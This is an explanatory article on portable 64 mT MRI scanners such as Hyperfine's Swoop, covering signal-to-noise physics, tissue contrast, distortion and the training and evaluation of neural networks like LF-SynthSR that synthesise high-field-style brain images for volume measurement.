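# Portable low-field MRI and AI models trained on high-field scans

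## Portable low-field MRI and the models trained on other scanners

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a magnet and radio waves to make pictures of soft tissue. The magnet aligns a small excess of the hydrogen nuclei in the body's water and fat, a radio pulse tips them out of line, and coils near the patient detect the faint signal they emit as they realign. A computer turns this raw signal, called k-space data, into an image. Stronger magnets produce stronger signals, and hospitals have mostly bought strong ones. *Low-field and portable MRI technology* (Kravchenko, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 66% of the nearly 40 million MRI scans done each year in the United States use 1.5-tesla (T) machines and another 15 to 18% use 3 T machines. Radiologists call imaging at either strength high-field MRI. Developers trained most of today's brain-imaging software on high-field scans.

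Portable low-field MRI scanners use a much weaker magnetic field than fixed hospital scanners so that they can be moved. The best-known portable machine works at about 64 millitesla (mT), one forty-seventh of 3 T, and its images are coarser and noisier than those from a fixed scanner. Physicians can still read many of these images, but software trained on high-field scans may not work well on them. Software that makes them look like high-field scans may add anatomy that the scanner did not measure.

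### The Swoop scanner

The Swoop is a wheeled MRI scanner for the head made by Hyperfine, a company in Guilford, Connecticut, that Jonathan Rothberg founded in 2014. According to Hyperfine's *AI-Powered Portable MRI System Specification Summary*, the current model weighs about 1,400 pounds (635 kg), stands 144 cm high and is 81 cm wide. An operator drives it through doorways with a joystick, plugs it into an ordinary wall socket and runs the scan from an iPad. It draws at most 950 watts. Its permanent magnet needs no liquid helium, and a partial radio shield on the scanner replaces the shielded room that a conventional machine requires.

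The Swoop produces the four common kinds of brain image. T1-weighted images separate grey matter from white matter well. T2-weighted images make fluid bright, and FLAIR images darken it so that lesions beside it stand out. Diffusion-weighted images (DWI) show where water moves less freely than usual, an early sign of stroke. Each scan takes 2.5 to 10 minutes, and a full examination takes about 25 minutes.

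Hyperfine announced the first US clearance of its Swoop scanner in February 2020, for patients aged two and up. Its list of clearances dates the extension to all ages to August of that year. In its latest clearance, from August, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) found the updated Swoop "substantially equivalent" to the version already on sale. Hyperfine may market the device for imaging the inside of the head "where full diagnostic examination is not clinically practical", and the images can help with a diagnosis "when interpreted by a trained physician". This wording does not make the Swoop a substitute for a hospital scanner, and Hyperfine also presents it as a complement to conventional MRI in its annual report for 2025.

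Hyperfine's first customers were mostly critical care units, where moving a patient on a ventilator to the MRI suite is slow and risky. In 2025 the company also began to market to emergency departments, neurology offices and distributors abroad. It sold 12 systems in the second quarter of 2026, up from 8 a year earlier (Hyperfine, 2026), and Quartr's *Hyperfine (HYPR) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives a worldwide total of just over 200. Portable scans are therefore scarce compared with the tens of millions of high-field scans that hospitals make every year, which is one reason developers keep using models trained on images from other scanners.

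*Diagnostic performance of ultra-low-field neurological magnetic resonance imaging* (Lockwood and Barrett, 2026) pooled 17 studies of how well physicians read images from one scanner model, excluding studies that used AI to read or enhance the images. Sensitivity, the share of abnormal cases that readers caught, was 90%. Specificity, the share of normal cases that they correctly passed, was 98%. Readers had difficulty with lesions smaller than 6 mm. The pooled figures probably overstate accuracy, because the studies were small (8 to 189 scans, with one or two readers each) and six of them included no normal patients. They still suggest that the scans contain real information about large abnormalities.

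### Other ultra-low-field scanners, and the machines above them

Lockwood and Barrett define ultra-low-field MRI as below 0.1 T, low-field MRI as 0.1 to 1 T, and high-field MRI as 1.5 to 3 T. *MRI and Implant Safety at Low‐Field and Ultralow‐Field Strengths* instead uses "low-field" for 0.01 to 0.1 T, a range which includes the Swoop, while Kravchenko and colleagues use it for everything under 1.5 T. "Low-field" results can therefore come from machines with very different signals, so readers have to look up the field strength.

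Several research groups, including teams at the University of Hong Kong and Leiden University Medical Center, have built their own scanners with fields near 0.05 T. *Quo Vadis MRI?* describes two common designs. The Hong Kong group places the patient between two magnetic poles, while Leiden uses a Halbach array, a ring of small magnets whose fields add up inside the ring and largely cancel outside it. Both designs are light and simple, but they produce uneven fields. *Qualitative and quantitative hard-tissue MRI with portable Halbach scanners* lists vehicles, sporting events and private homes among the places where researchers have tried Halbach scanners. Morales (2026) reported in *Open-source 3D-printed portable MRI machine built for under $70,000* that the OSI2 ONE, an open-source portable scanner, costs less than $70,000 to build. The Promaxo scanner has a field of 0.066 T, almost the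 same as the Swoop's, but is used to guide prostate biopsies.

Scanners at 0.3 to 0.55 T are in a different class from the portable 0.064 T Swoop. The Magnetom Free.Max from Siemens Healthineers has a 0.55 T superconducting magnet, more than eight times the Swoop's field strength, and is not portable. The FDA cleared a sister model, the Free.XL, in November 2026 for use during procedures such as biopsies, according to Imaging Technology News' *Siemens Healthineers Gets FDA Clearance of Magnetom Free.XL MR System* (2026). In one comparison that Kravchenko and colleagues cite, a 0.55 T scanner matched a 1.5 T scanner in detecting acute strokes, at 92.9% sensitivity. That result is encouraging for 0.55 T scanners but is very little evidence of how well scanners perform at 0.064 T.

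### Acquisition shift

Developers train a brain-imaging model on examples, such as scans paired with outlines that experts drew on them. The model's accuracy on new scans depends on how closely they resemble the training examples. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts the possible mismatches by cause. It distinguishes the true anatomy Z, which nobody observes directly, from the image X that a scanner makes of it and the label Y that the model should predict.

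Acquisition shift means that the same head (Z) yields a different image (X), so the probability P(X | Z) differs between training and use. Scanner, resolution, contrast and protocol can all cause it, and *RadEdit* (2023) also counts the scanner's software as a cause. Population shift is a change in P(Z), the mix of heads scanned, for example because the patients are older. Castro and colleagues illustrate both with a model trained on 3 T scans of mostly older people and then deployed on ordinary 1.5 T scanners.

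Their example halves the field, whereas the step from 3 T to the Swoop divides it by 47 and changes four properties of the image together. Noise rises relative to signal. The voxels, the blocks of tissue that each image value averages over, change shape: a standard T1-weighted Swoop scan has voxels of 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 mm, while many research scans at 3 T use 1 mm cubes. The cortex is only two to four millimetres thick, so one such Swoop voxel often mixes grey matter with white matter or fluid. (The August 2026 clearance added versions with isotropic, or equal-sided, voxels for three of the four kinds of scan.) Tissue contrast also changes, because the times nuclei take to settle back depend on the field, and not all in the same way. Váša and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry*, call identical contrast at the two field strengths "non-trivial" to produce. Finally, uneven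 magnetic fields distort the geometry of the image, and the Swoop's software has to correct for that in every scan.

Castro and colleagues describe the usual first steps for handling acquisition shift, which are to align the new images with the old ones, resample them to a common resolution and rescale their brightness. These steps have limited benefit for portable scans. Resampling a 5 mm slab to 1 mm slices produces five times as many voxels but adds no new measurements. Rescaling can brighten a whole image, but it cannot create contrast between two tissues that appear equally grey.

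When the scanner changes, the patients often change too. Portable machines are used for people too ill to move and people rarely included in MRI research. For instance, according to a Hyperfine filing, Gates Foundation grants placed 25 Swoop scanners with investigators who study the effects of maternal anaemia, malnutrition, infection and birth injury. If a model trained on healthy adults at 3 T fails on a malnourished infant at 64 mT, we can't tell from the failure alone whether the scanner or the patient caused it, and the remedies differ. Castro and colleagues argue that, for tasks such as segmentation, a well-fitted model carries over to a new population as long as the training data included similar people. Adding more varied patients may therefore be enough if the population is the problem, but if those patients are scanned at 3 T, the model still won't learn what a 64 mT image looks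 like.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) groups differences in populations, devices and protocols together as "conditional shift", a change in how images look given the disease. That may suit a statistician who wants to correct the total effect. For portable MRI, separating population differences from device and protocol differences seems more useful, because researchers can test the separation by scanning the same person on both machines within a short time. The anatomy then hardly changes, and the remaining difference comes from the acquisition and from chance variation between scans. However, a study that discards its noisiest portable scans before testing understates the shift a clinic will encounter.

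### How researchers score agreement

Paired scans give two measurements of each person, and the common scores for comparing them assess different things. In an invented example, software measures one brain structure in five people on both machines, and every portable volume comes out 20% too large.

| Person | High-field volume (ml) | Portable volume (ml) | Difference (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
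| B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| E | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. Pairs that lie exactly on any rising line have an r of 1, the highest possible value, so r is exactly 1 here even though every volume is wrong and only the order of the five people is right.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between people. It has two common versions. The consistency version ignores a constant offset between the machines and gives 0.98 in this example. The absolute-agreement version counts the offset as error and gives 0.80, which many researchers would still call good. If a paper reports an ICC without naming the version, readers can't tell whether it counts a constant offset as error.

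Bias and limits of agreement show, in millilitres, how far two sets of measurements differ. The bias is the average difference, here 0.6 ml. The limits lie 1.96 standard deviations above and below the bias, at about 0.3 and 0.9 ml, and should contain about 95% of individual differences.

Whether a bias matters depends on how the measurements are used. If a clinic treats volumes under 2.8 ml as shrunken, persons A and B fall below the cutoff on the high-field scanner, but only A does on the portable Swoop. If person C has a first scan at 3 T and a follow-up on the Swoop, the structure appears to have grown by 20% even if its size hasn't changed. If both scans are done on the Swoop, a true loss of 5% would still measure as 5%, provided the Swoop overestimates both volumes by 20%.

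Volumes don't show whether two segmentations cover the same place, so researchers use the Dice score, which is twice the volume the segmentations share divided by the sum of their volumes. If a segmentation from a portable scan encloses the whole true structure but is 20% too large, it scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 1.2), or 0.91. Two segmentations of equal volume that don't overlap score 0. The same error at the edge lowers the score more for a small structure than for a large one, so a score of 0.7 reflects a smaller edge error for a tiny lesion than for a whole lobe.

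Two further scores compare whole images. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared difference in brightness between an image and a reference in decibels, relative to the brightest possible value; higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, averages the results and reaches 1 for identical images. Because both scores rely on averages, an error in a small area barely changes them. A lesion 5 mm across fills about one part in 18,000 of a 1.2-litre brain. If software erased a lesion of that size that differed from the surrounding tissue by half the brightness range, a PSNR of 25 decibels over the brain would fall by about 0.02 decibels.

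### Invented detail

Invented detail, which the literature calls hallucination, is structure in a model's output that the patient does not have or that the scan gives no evidence for. Detail that happens to be correct still counts as invented if the scan gives no evidence for it. A voxel of 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 mm has the volume of about thirteen 1 mm cubes, and a scan records something close to their average. Many different arrangements of thirteen values share the same average, so a model that outputs a finer image has to choose among them, using neighbouring voxels and what it learned from the brains in its training data. The choice will often be right in a typical brain. It is most likely to be wrong where the anatomy is unusual, which is frequently why a physician ordered the scan. The definition also covers erased lesions, since the patient does not have the healthy-looking tissue that replaces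 the lesion in the output.

Machine learning can be used at three stages. The first is reconstruction, which computes the image from k-space data. The Swoop has used deep learning for this since late 2021, and Hyperfine states in the FDA's clearance summary that its models are "explicitly prevented from changing image features including pathology". This claim describes how the company trains the models, and it needs supporting measurements. The second stage is enhancement, in which separate software sharpens the finished image or makes it resemble a high-field scan. The original image still exists, so a reader can compare the two. The third stage is segmentation or diagnosis, which produces an outline, a volume or a probability of disease. A physician can check an outline against the underlying scan. But if the software reports only a volume, and computed it from an enhanced image, that volume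 includes any tissue that the enhancement step falsely added.

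## Signal, resolution and contrast at 64 millitesla

A weaker magnet produces less signal, which limits what an MRI scan can record before any software processes it. Larger voxels and longer scans make up for some of the lost signal, but larger voxels reduce detail.

### Why the signal falls

Hydrogen nuclei act as tiny magnets, and heat keeps their directions almost random. At body temperature in a 3 T scanner, nuclei pointing along the field outnumber those pointing against it by about 10 in every million. This excess produces the signal and is proportional to the field, so at 64 mT it is only about 0.2 in every million.

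The field also sets how fast the magnetisation rotates after a radio pulse, which is 128 million times a second at 3 T and 2.7 million at 64 mT. This rotation induces a voltage in the receiving coil, and slower rotation induces a lower voltage. Because the field affects both the size of the magnetisation and its rotation speed, *Low‐field MRI* (Marques, Simonis and Webb, 2019) gives the signal as proportional to the square of the field. A 64 mT field is 47 times weaker than a 3 T field, so the voltage is about 2,200 times lower.

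Noise falls too, though by less. Heat makes electric charges jostle in the coil's wire and in the patient's body, and each source produces a random voltage proportional to the square root of its electrical resistance. The coil's resistance grows with the square root of the field B, because faster currents crowd into the surface of the wire. The body's resistance grows with B². Coil noise is thus proportional to B^(1/4) and body noise to B. Dividing the signal by each gives two limiting laws for the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

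- If the body produces most of the noise, SNR ∝ B² / B = B.
- If the coil produces most of the noise, SNR ∝ B² / B^(1/4) = B^(7/4).

Marques and colleagues use an exponent of 3/2 between 0.25 and 1 T, where the coil and the body may contribute about equally to the noise. Most noise comes from the coil below about 5 MHz, which corresponds to 0.12 T, according to Sarracanie and Salameh's *Low-Field MRI* (2020). The Swoop operates in that range, at 2.7 MHz. Going from 3 T to 64 mT reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 47 with an exponent of 1, 320 with 3/2 and 840 with 7/4.

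No single exponent describes the loss of signal-to-noise ratio between 3 T and 64 mT, because most of the noise comes from the body at 3 T and from the coil at 64 mT. When both noise sources are included, the ratio falls by a factor of about 90 if they are equal at 5 MHz, and about 220 if they are equal at 0.5 T. The true figure depends on how well the coils are built, but a factor of 840 is probably too pessimistic.

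Marques and colleagues also calculated that the contrast between grey and white matter, relative to noise, falls more slowly than SNR as the field weakens. For a simple scan with its timing re-optimised at each field, this contrast fell roughly in proportion to the field (exponents of 0.90 to 1.04), whereas they assumed an exponent of 3/2 for SNR. This is partly because T1, a recovery time, is shorter at low field, so the scanner can repeat its pulses sooner. Extending the result to 64 mT would be risky because coil noise is relatively larger there. The calculation also assumes long recording periods after each pulse, which distort the image in a portable scanner's uneven field.

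### Larger voxels and longer scans

SNR is proportional to voxel volume and to the square root of scan time. A standard T1-weighted Swoop voxel measures 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 mm, or 12.8 mm³, so it recovers a factor of 12.8 in SNR compared with a 1 mm cube. Averaging repeated measurements is much less efficient, because doubling the SNR takes four times as long.

| Main source of noise | Exponent | SNR loss from 3 T to 64 mT | Loss left with 12.8 mm³ voxels | Extra scan time needed to recover the rest |
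|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 1 | 47× | 3.7× | 13× |
| Body and coil equally | 3/2 | 320× | 25× | 630× |
| Coil | 7/4 | 840× | 66× | 4,300× |

Even under the mildest of these laws, which gives a 47-fold loss in signal-to-noise ratio, matching a five-minute 3 T scan with 1 mm cubic voxels would take more than seven days of averaging. The Swoop's measurements are therefore noisier, and its software removes some of the noise afterwards.

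Two of the Swoop's T2-weighted scans show the trade-off between scan time, resolution and SNR. In Hyperfine's specification, the fast version takes 2.5 minutes with voxels of 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 mm, and the standard version takes 6 minutes with voxels of 1.3 × 1.3 × 5 mm. The longer scan time multiplies the SNR by 1.55, and the smaller voxel size multiplies it by 0.66. If the other settings match, the two scans have almost the same SNR, and the extra 3.5 minutes allow voxels that are 0.3 mm narrower.

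Thick slices make small lesions harder to see. A lesion of 50 microlitres (50 mm³) fills fifty 1 mm cubes but only about four T1-weighted Swoop voxels. In the Swoop's diffusion-weighted images, with voxels of 2.4 × 2.4 × 6 mm, it fills less than one and a half voxels. If the lesion is round, it is 4.6 mm across, less than the thickness of one slice.

No T1-weighted voxel can then lie wholly inside the lesion. If the lesion sits in the middle of a slice, it fills 88% of the voxel at the lesion's centre, and normal tissue in the other 12% dilutes its contrast. If it straddles the boundary between two slices, it fills at most 44% of any voxel. Radiologists call this dilution the partial-volume effect. Moving the patient 2.5 mm further into the scanner can therefore halve the lesion's contrast. A round lesion 3 mm across fills 54% of a voxel at best and 27% at a slice boundary. The physicians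 in Lockwood and Barrett's pooled studies, who had difficulty with lesions under 6 mm, faced this effect as well as noise.

Voxel shape matters as well as volume. A 12.8 mm³ cube would have the same SNR as the slab, but with sides of 2.3 mm it would fit entirely inside the 4.6 mm lesion. This is an argument for the isotropic scans in the August 2026 clearance, although a 2.3 mm cube shows less detail within each slice than a 1.6 mm slab does. Voxel size is only a nominal limit on resolution, so researchers have to measure how much fine detail a 64 mT scan shares with a 3 T scan of the same head.

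### Grey and white matter look more alike

After a radio pulse, the magnetisation recovers along the field with a time constant T1, while the signal fades with a time constant T2 as the nuclei fall out of phase. Both constants vary between tissues. A T1-weighted scan repeats its pulses before tissues with a long T1 have recovered, so those tissues look dark. A T2-weighted scan records the signal after a delay, so tissues whose signal fades slowly look bright.

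Jordanova, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *In vivo quantitative MRI*, measured T1 and T2 on a Swoop in 10 healthy volunteers. O'Reilly and Webb (2021), in *In vivo T1 and T2 relaxation time maps of brain tissue*, had measured both on a custom-built 50 mT scanner. For comparison, the 3 T values below come from normal or normal-appearing tissue in 49 people, reported in *Fast whole brain relaxometry with Magnetic Resonance Spin TomogrAphy in Time-domain (MR-STAT)*.

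| Field | T1, white matter (ms) | T1, grey matter (ms) | T2, white matter (ms) | T2, grey matter (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 T | 658 | 1,086 | 48 | 74 |
| 64 mT | 254 | 377 | 81 | 105 |
| 50 mT | 275 | 327 | 102 | 102 |

On the Swoop, T1 falls to between a third and two fifths of its 3 T value, and the T1 gap between grey and white matter shrinks from 428 to 123 ms. The change in T2 is less certain. *Towards a barrier-free anthropomorphic brain phantom for quantitative magnetic resonance imaging* lists ranges of published T2 values at 3 T that reach 75 ms in white matter and 100 ms in grey matter, and the Swoop's values are only slightly longer than those upper values.

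In a simple scan that repeats one 90-degree pulse, the shorter T1 at 64 mT reduces the contrast between grey and white matter, if T2 and differences in water content are ignored. At 3 T, a repetition time of about 840 ms gives the largest difference between the two tissues, 18% of the full signal. The same setting at 64 mT gives 7%, because both tissues have almost fully recovered before the next pulse. Shortening the repetition time to about 310 ms raises the difference to 14%, which is still below the 18% at 3 T.

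With O'Reilly and Webb's T1 values, the best possible difference is only 6%, so it matters which measurements are right. Jordanova and colleagues took their values from regions of 2 × 2 voxels. They chose these regions by eye, in places where grey and white matter appeared different, which could exaggerate the gap. Their automatic method also has a weakness, because it assigned each voxel to a tissue using the same value they wanted to measure. Both groups agree that automatic sorting by T2 could not separate grey matter from white.

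Marques and colleagues quote a formula that fits T1 measurements between 0.2 and 7 T. Extrapolated to 64 mT, it gives a T1 of 204 ms for white matter and 305 ms for grey matter, about a fifth below the times that Jordanova and colleagues measured. A developer who simulates portable scans with that formula would get the contrast somewhat wrong.

The T1 of the fluid around and inside the brain, unlike that of brain tissue, hardly depends on field strength. At 50 mT, O'Reilly and Webb measured it at 3,695 ms, eleven times the value for grey matter. The edges of the fluid-filled ventricles should therefore stay clear on a portable scan even where the border between the cortex and the white matter fades. Accurate segmentation of the ventricles is thus weak evidence that a model will segment the cortex well.

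Magnetic susceptibility is the degree to which a material becomes magnetised in a field. Air, metal and iron in old blood differ from brain tissue in susceptibility, so they disturb the field around them, and nearby signal shifts or disappears. *New clinical opportunities of low-field MRI* notes that these disturbances are proportional to the main field. They are therefore 47 times weaker at 64 mT than at 3 T, which reduces distortion and signal loss near the sinuses and metal implants. But some hospital scans use the same signal loss to find small bleeds, and it largely vanishes at 64 mT. The FDA's clearance summary for the Swoop lists no scans of this type.

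### Distortion and radio interference

An MRI scanner locates tissue by the frequency of its signal. Gradient coils add a field that rises steadily across the head, so each position has its own frequency, and the computer converts frequency into position. Where the main field is too strong, the frequency is too high and the computer puts the tissue in the wrong place.

Marques and colleagues write that an MRI magnet's field should be uniform to within parts per million. Sarracanie and Salameh describe a 50 mT Halbach magnet whose field varied by about 2,500 parts per million over a 20 cm sphere. With a gradient of 4.5 mT per metre during recording, that variation would misplace the most extreme points by 28 mm relative to each other without correction. Correction normally starts from a map of the uneven field, but in such a magnet the map is distorted too. In *Image distortion correction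 for MRI in low field permanent magnet systems*, Koolstra, O’Reilly and colleagues (2021) addressed this by scanning twice with a small shift in the timing of a gradient, so that the k-space data contained information about the field.

The gradient coils also introduce error. The laws of electromagnetism do not allow a field to vary steadily in one component alone, so every gradient also creates unwanted components, called concomitant fields. These are negligible only when the main field is much stronger. In *Characterization of concomitant gradient fields and their effects on image distortions*, de Vos, Remis and Webb (2023) measure the severity of these fields as the gradient strength times the image width, divided by the main field. Their 46 mT Halbach scanner reaches 0.082, compared with 0.007 for a 1.5 T scanner taking a wide image of the spine.

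De Vos and colleagues measured only modest distortion when they imaged a set of water-filled tubes with the gradients at full strength. The largest displacement was 1.4 mm, close to the 1.5 mm their equations predicted. They expect little warping or blurring in basic scans. The Swoop has a different magnet design, so its displacements won't match these exactly, but the results suggest that the uneven main field distorts the brain's shape more.

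Diffusion-weighted imaging is more exposed to unwanted gradients because it relies on strong intended ones. Olsson, Mortensen and colleagues (2026), in *Concomitant Gradient Effects Across Field Strengths and Gradient Amplitudes*, simulated scanners from 0.03 to 7 T. The unwanted gradient grows with the square of the intended one and with distance from the scanner's centre, and shrinks as the main field rises. For gradient pulses that are not symmetrical in time, the signal error reached 100% in the worst cases, but redesigning the pulses brought it below 1% on most of the simulated scanners. Symmetrical pulses avoid this signal loss but leave a smaller error, in which the strength of the diffusion weighting varies with position in the head.

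Hyperfine says the Swoop's built-in shield only "partially blocks" radio interference from outside the scanner. Nearby equipment can emit at frequencies around 2.7 MHz, and the patient's body acts as an antenna that carries the interference into the coil. Interference at a single frequency leaves a line across the image called a zipper artefact. Extra sensors can record the interference so that software can subtract an estimate of it, but the remaining interference depends on the room and the equipment switched on in it. Identical scanners on different wards may therefore produce different noise.

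Removing interference can also affect the measurement. Jordanova and colleagues found that their method underestimated long T2 times, and they list Hyperfine's proprietary steps for keeping images clean among the possible causes.

### Swoop Models 1 and 2

Hyperfine now has two versions of the scanner in use. The FDA cleared the second in May 2025, and its summary compares their hardware (FDA, 2025).

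| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 63.3 ± 2.0 mT | 64.9 mT |
| Opening for the patient (width × height) | 61 × 31 cm | 91 × 34 cm |
| Magnet weight | 320 kg | 323 kg |
| Maximum gradient, x / y / z (mT/m) | 24 / 23 / 39 | 34 / 33 / 66 |
| Time to reach maximum, x / y / z (ms) | 2.1 / 2.0 / 3.8 | 1.8 / 1.8 / 5.1 |

Model 1 and Model 2 have nearly the same field strength. Model 2's field is 2.5% stronger, which would raise the SNR by about 4% even under the steepest scaling law, and its nominal value lies within Model 1's tolerance. If Model 2 produces visibly better images, something other than field strength is responsible.

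The gradients differ much more. Model 2's are about 40% stronger in two directions and 70% stronger in the third. Stronger gradients can apply the same diffusion weighting in less time, so less of the signal fades before the scanner records it. The August 2026 clearance includes a higher-resolution diffusion scan for Model 2 only. Stronger gradients also produce a stronger unwanted gradient. By the scaling rule of Olsson and colleagues, the unwanted gradient at full power is nearly three times as strong in Model 2's strongest direction as in Model 1's. The FDA's summaries list higher slew rates (how fast the gradients change) for Model 1, but the two models' figures are not comparable. Model 1's are about twice its maximum gradient divided by its rise time, while Model 2's equal that quotient.

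The new scanner model introduces a small acquisition shift of its own. A network adapted to scans from Model 1 may not have learned the noise, distortion and diffusion weighting of Model 2, even though the scanners share a name and have nearly the same field strength.

### What high-field training leaves out

Developers usually train a network on both the original scans and altered copies of them, which is called augmentation. Ordinary augmentation flips, rotates and stretches the image, changes its overall brightness and contrast, and often adds some noise or blur. It imitates random noise better than it imitates the other changes at 64 mT, provided that developers add far more noise than high-field scans contain. The coils also cause smooth shading across the image, as they do in high-field scanners.

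Thick slices take more care to simulate because ordinary blur spreads equally in every direction, whereas a portable scan averages over 5 mm in one direction and 1.6 mm in the other two. Changes in tissue contrast are even harder to simulate. Adjusting brightness can bring the intensities of grey and white matter closer together, but it also reduces the noise already in the image by the same factor, so the two tissues remain as easy to separate as before.

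Wu, Chen and Nayak (2016), in *Minimum Field Strength Simulator for Proton Density Weighted MRI*, simulated lower-field data by scaling the signal and noise in raw high-field data. They limited the method to images that mainly reflect water content, where changes in T1 and T2 matter least, but most brain scans are more sensitive to those changes.

Domain randomisation varies the training images far more widely than any real scanner would. In *Uncertainty-Aware 3D Residual Wavelet Diffusion for Ultra Low-Field MRI Super-Resolution*, Yeow, Beament and colleagues (2026) start from a high-field scan, assign new random brightnesses to grey matter, white matter and fluid, and add coil shading and motion blur. Then they discard fine detail in k-space, leaving a resolution as coarse as 6 mm, and add noise. These steps cover most of what a weaker field does to signal, resolution and contrast in a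 healthy brain. It is less certain how well they cover lesions, because lesions have no separate class and the method therefore does not simulate how their T1 and T2 change with field strength.

Yeow and colleagues' method for degrading scans includes neither radio interference nor distortion from an uneven magnetic field. They warp the heads at random, but before creating the degraded copy, so the degraded scan and its high-field target have the same warped shape. The network is therefore not trained to recognise tissue that the scanner has put in the wrong place, and it relies on the scanner's own software to have corrected the geometry first.

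Training on images with random contrast and resolution also doesn't guarantee good results on real portable scans. Yeow and colleagues tested SynthSeg, a segmentation model trained this way, on 19 healthy volunteers they had scanned at both 64 mT and 3 T. When they only interpolated the portable scans to a finer grid, the median Dice score against SynthSeg's own segmentation of the 3 T scans was 0.42. Imperfect alignment between the two scans could lower that score, but probably not by much, since the same procedure gave scores of up to 0.81 when other software enhanced the portable scans first.

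## Measuring brain volumes by first synthesising a high-field scan

Neurologists measure the volumes of brain structures to follow diseases that shrink them, such as Alzheimer's disease. Most software for this expects a T1-weighted scan with 1 mm cubic voxels. In 2022 a group led from Massachusetts General Hospital used a neural network to turn portable scans into synthetic images of this kind, then measured the volumes on those images. Many later studies measuring brain volumes from portable scans have used the same two steps.

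### Eleven patients scanned on both machines

In *Quantitative Brain Morphometry of Portable Low-Field-Strength MRI Using Super-Resolution Machine Learning*, Iglesias, Schleicher and colleagues (2022) started with 24 patients who had neurological symptoms and were due for a conventional high-field MRI scan (1.5 to 3 T). Each patient also had T1- and T2-weighted scans on a Swoop. The group segmented the high-field scans with SynthSeg to get the reference volumes.

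The group excluded 13 of the 24 patients. Five had portable scans that missed part of the cerebrum, three had moved too much, and five had a large stroke with swelling that pushed the surrounding brain out of place (mass effect). The remaining 11 had a mean age of 50, and two had stroke lesions.

The group first ran four segmentation programs directly on the portable scans. FreeSurfer and SynthSeg produced nothing usable. The table gives the correlation (r) between the high-field volumes and those from the other two programs, FSL-FIRST and SAMSEG. It also gives the correlation for the new network, LF-SynthSR, whose output the group segmented with SynthSeg.

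| Region | FSL-FIRST, portable scan | SAMSEG, portable scan | SynthSeg, synthetic scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cerebrum | – | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Cortex | – | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| White matter | – | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Ventricles | – | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Hippocampus | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Thalamus | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Caudate | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Putamen | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Amygdala | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
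| Pallidum | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

With 11 patients, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant. Nine of the 16 direct correlations did not exceed this threshold, while all ten from the synthetic images did.

Synthesis helped mainly in a few deep structures. For the hippocampus and the thalamus, the synthetic images gave significantly better results than both direct programs. For the whole cerebrum, they barely improved on SAMSEG, so the often-quoted 0.92 is not evidence that synthesis helps. For the amygdala and the pallidum, SAMSEG had a higher correlation on the original portable scans, but not significantly so.

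Eleven patients are enough to show that a correlation exists but too few to estimate its strength precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the hippocampus runs from about 0.51 to 0.96. The comparison also somewhat favoured the synthetic images, because SynthSeg drew the borders in both the synthetic images and the reference scans. Similar errors on both images of a patient would raise the correlation. Head size also contributes to the correlation. Larger heads tend to contain larger structures, so a method that did little more than estimate head size would still show some correlation in most regions.

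### Training without portable scans

Such a network can be trained on pairs of portable and high-field scans of the same people, but these pairs are scarce, and they are hard to align because the two scanners distort images of the head differently. Developers can instead reduce high-field scans to a portable scanner's resolution, though a reduced 3 T scan keeps the tissue contrast of the original. *Super-resolution of portable low-field MRI in real scenarios* (Laguna, Schleicher and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained this way fail to generalise.

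LF-SynthSR needs neither. Its training set was 20 high-field T1-weighted scans with 1 mm voxels, in which experts had labelled 36 brain regions by hand. Fourteen of the people were healthy and six had Alzheimer's disease. The network builds on a generator of artificial scans that Iglesias, Billot and colleagues (2021), in *Joint super-resolution and synthesis of 1 mm isotropic MP-RAGE volumes*, describe in detail. In outline, each training step works like this:

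1. Pick one of the labelled brains at random, and warp the scan and its labels together with a random rotation, stretch and smooth deformation.
2. Build a new image from the labels alone. For each label k, draw a random mean brightness μ_k and spread σ_k, then give every voxel with that label a random value from the normal distribution N(μ_k, σ_k²). The spread stands for both noise and natural variation within the tissue.
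3. Add smooth shading, like that from a receiving coil.
4. Blur the image and resample it into thick slices, so that neighbouring tissues mix, and interpolate it back to a 1 mm grid.
5. Feed this image to the network, compare the output with the warped original scan, and adjust the network to reduce the difference.

The artificial input and the real target come from the same label map, so they line up exactly. Training uses no real portable scans. After training, the user aligns a patient's T1- and T2-weighted Swoop scans and feeds them to the network, which returns one T1-weighted image with 1 mm voxels.

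The random contrast is an example of domain randomisation. If grey matter is darker than white matter in one training image and brighter in the next, the network can't identify a tissue by brightness alone. It has to rely on what stays the same, mostly the shape and arrangement of the structures. Iglesias told Physics World, in *AI creates high-resolution brain images from low-field strength MR scans*, that the aim is a network "agnostic to the appearance of the input images".

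The 2021 generator drew its brightness values around those expected for a chosen type of scan, though with wide variation. In *SynthSR*, Iglesias, Billot and colleagues (2023) randomised contrast, orientation, slice thickness and noise completely, so that one network could handle any brain scan. They also trained a specialised network on simulations of one scan type, FLAIR with 5 mm slices. On real scans of that type, it was slightly worse than the general network at separating people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. The group's explanation is that wide variation makes up for inaccuracies in the simulation. For instance, a slightly wrong T1 for grey matter at 64 mT would do less harm with random contrasts than with a fixed one.

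Brightness isn't the only thing the network has to get right. A small error in brightness at a faint border can move that border a long way when other software segments the image. The group therefore attached a second network, already trained to segment high-field scans, and added its errors to the training penalty. In the 2023 version the penalty is

|Y − f(X)| + 0.25 × (1 − Dice),

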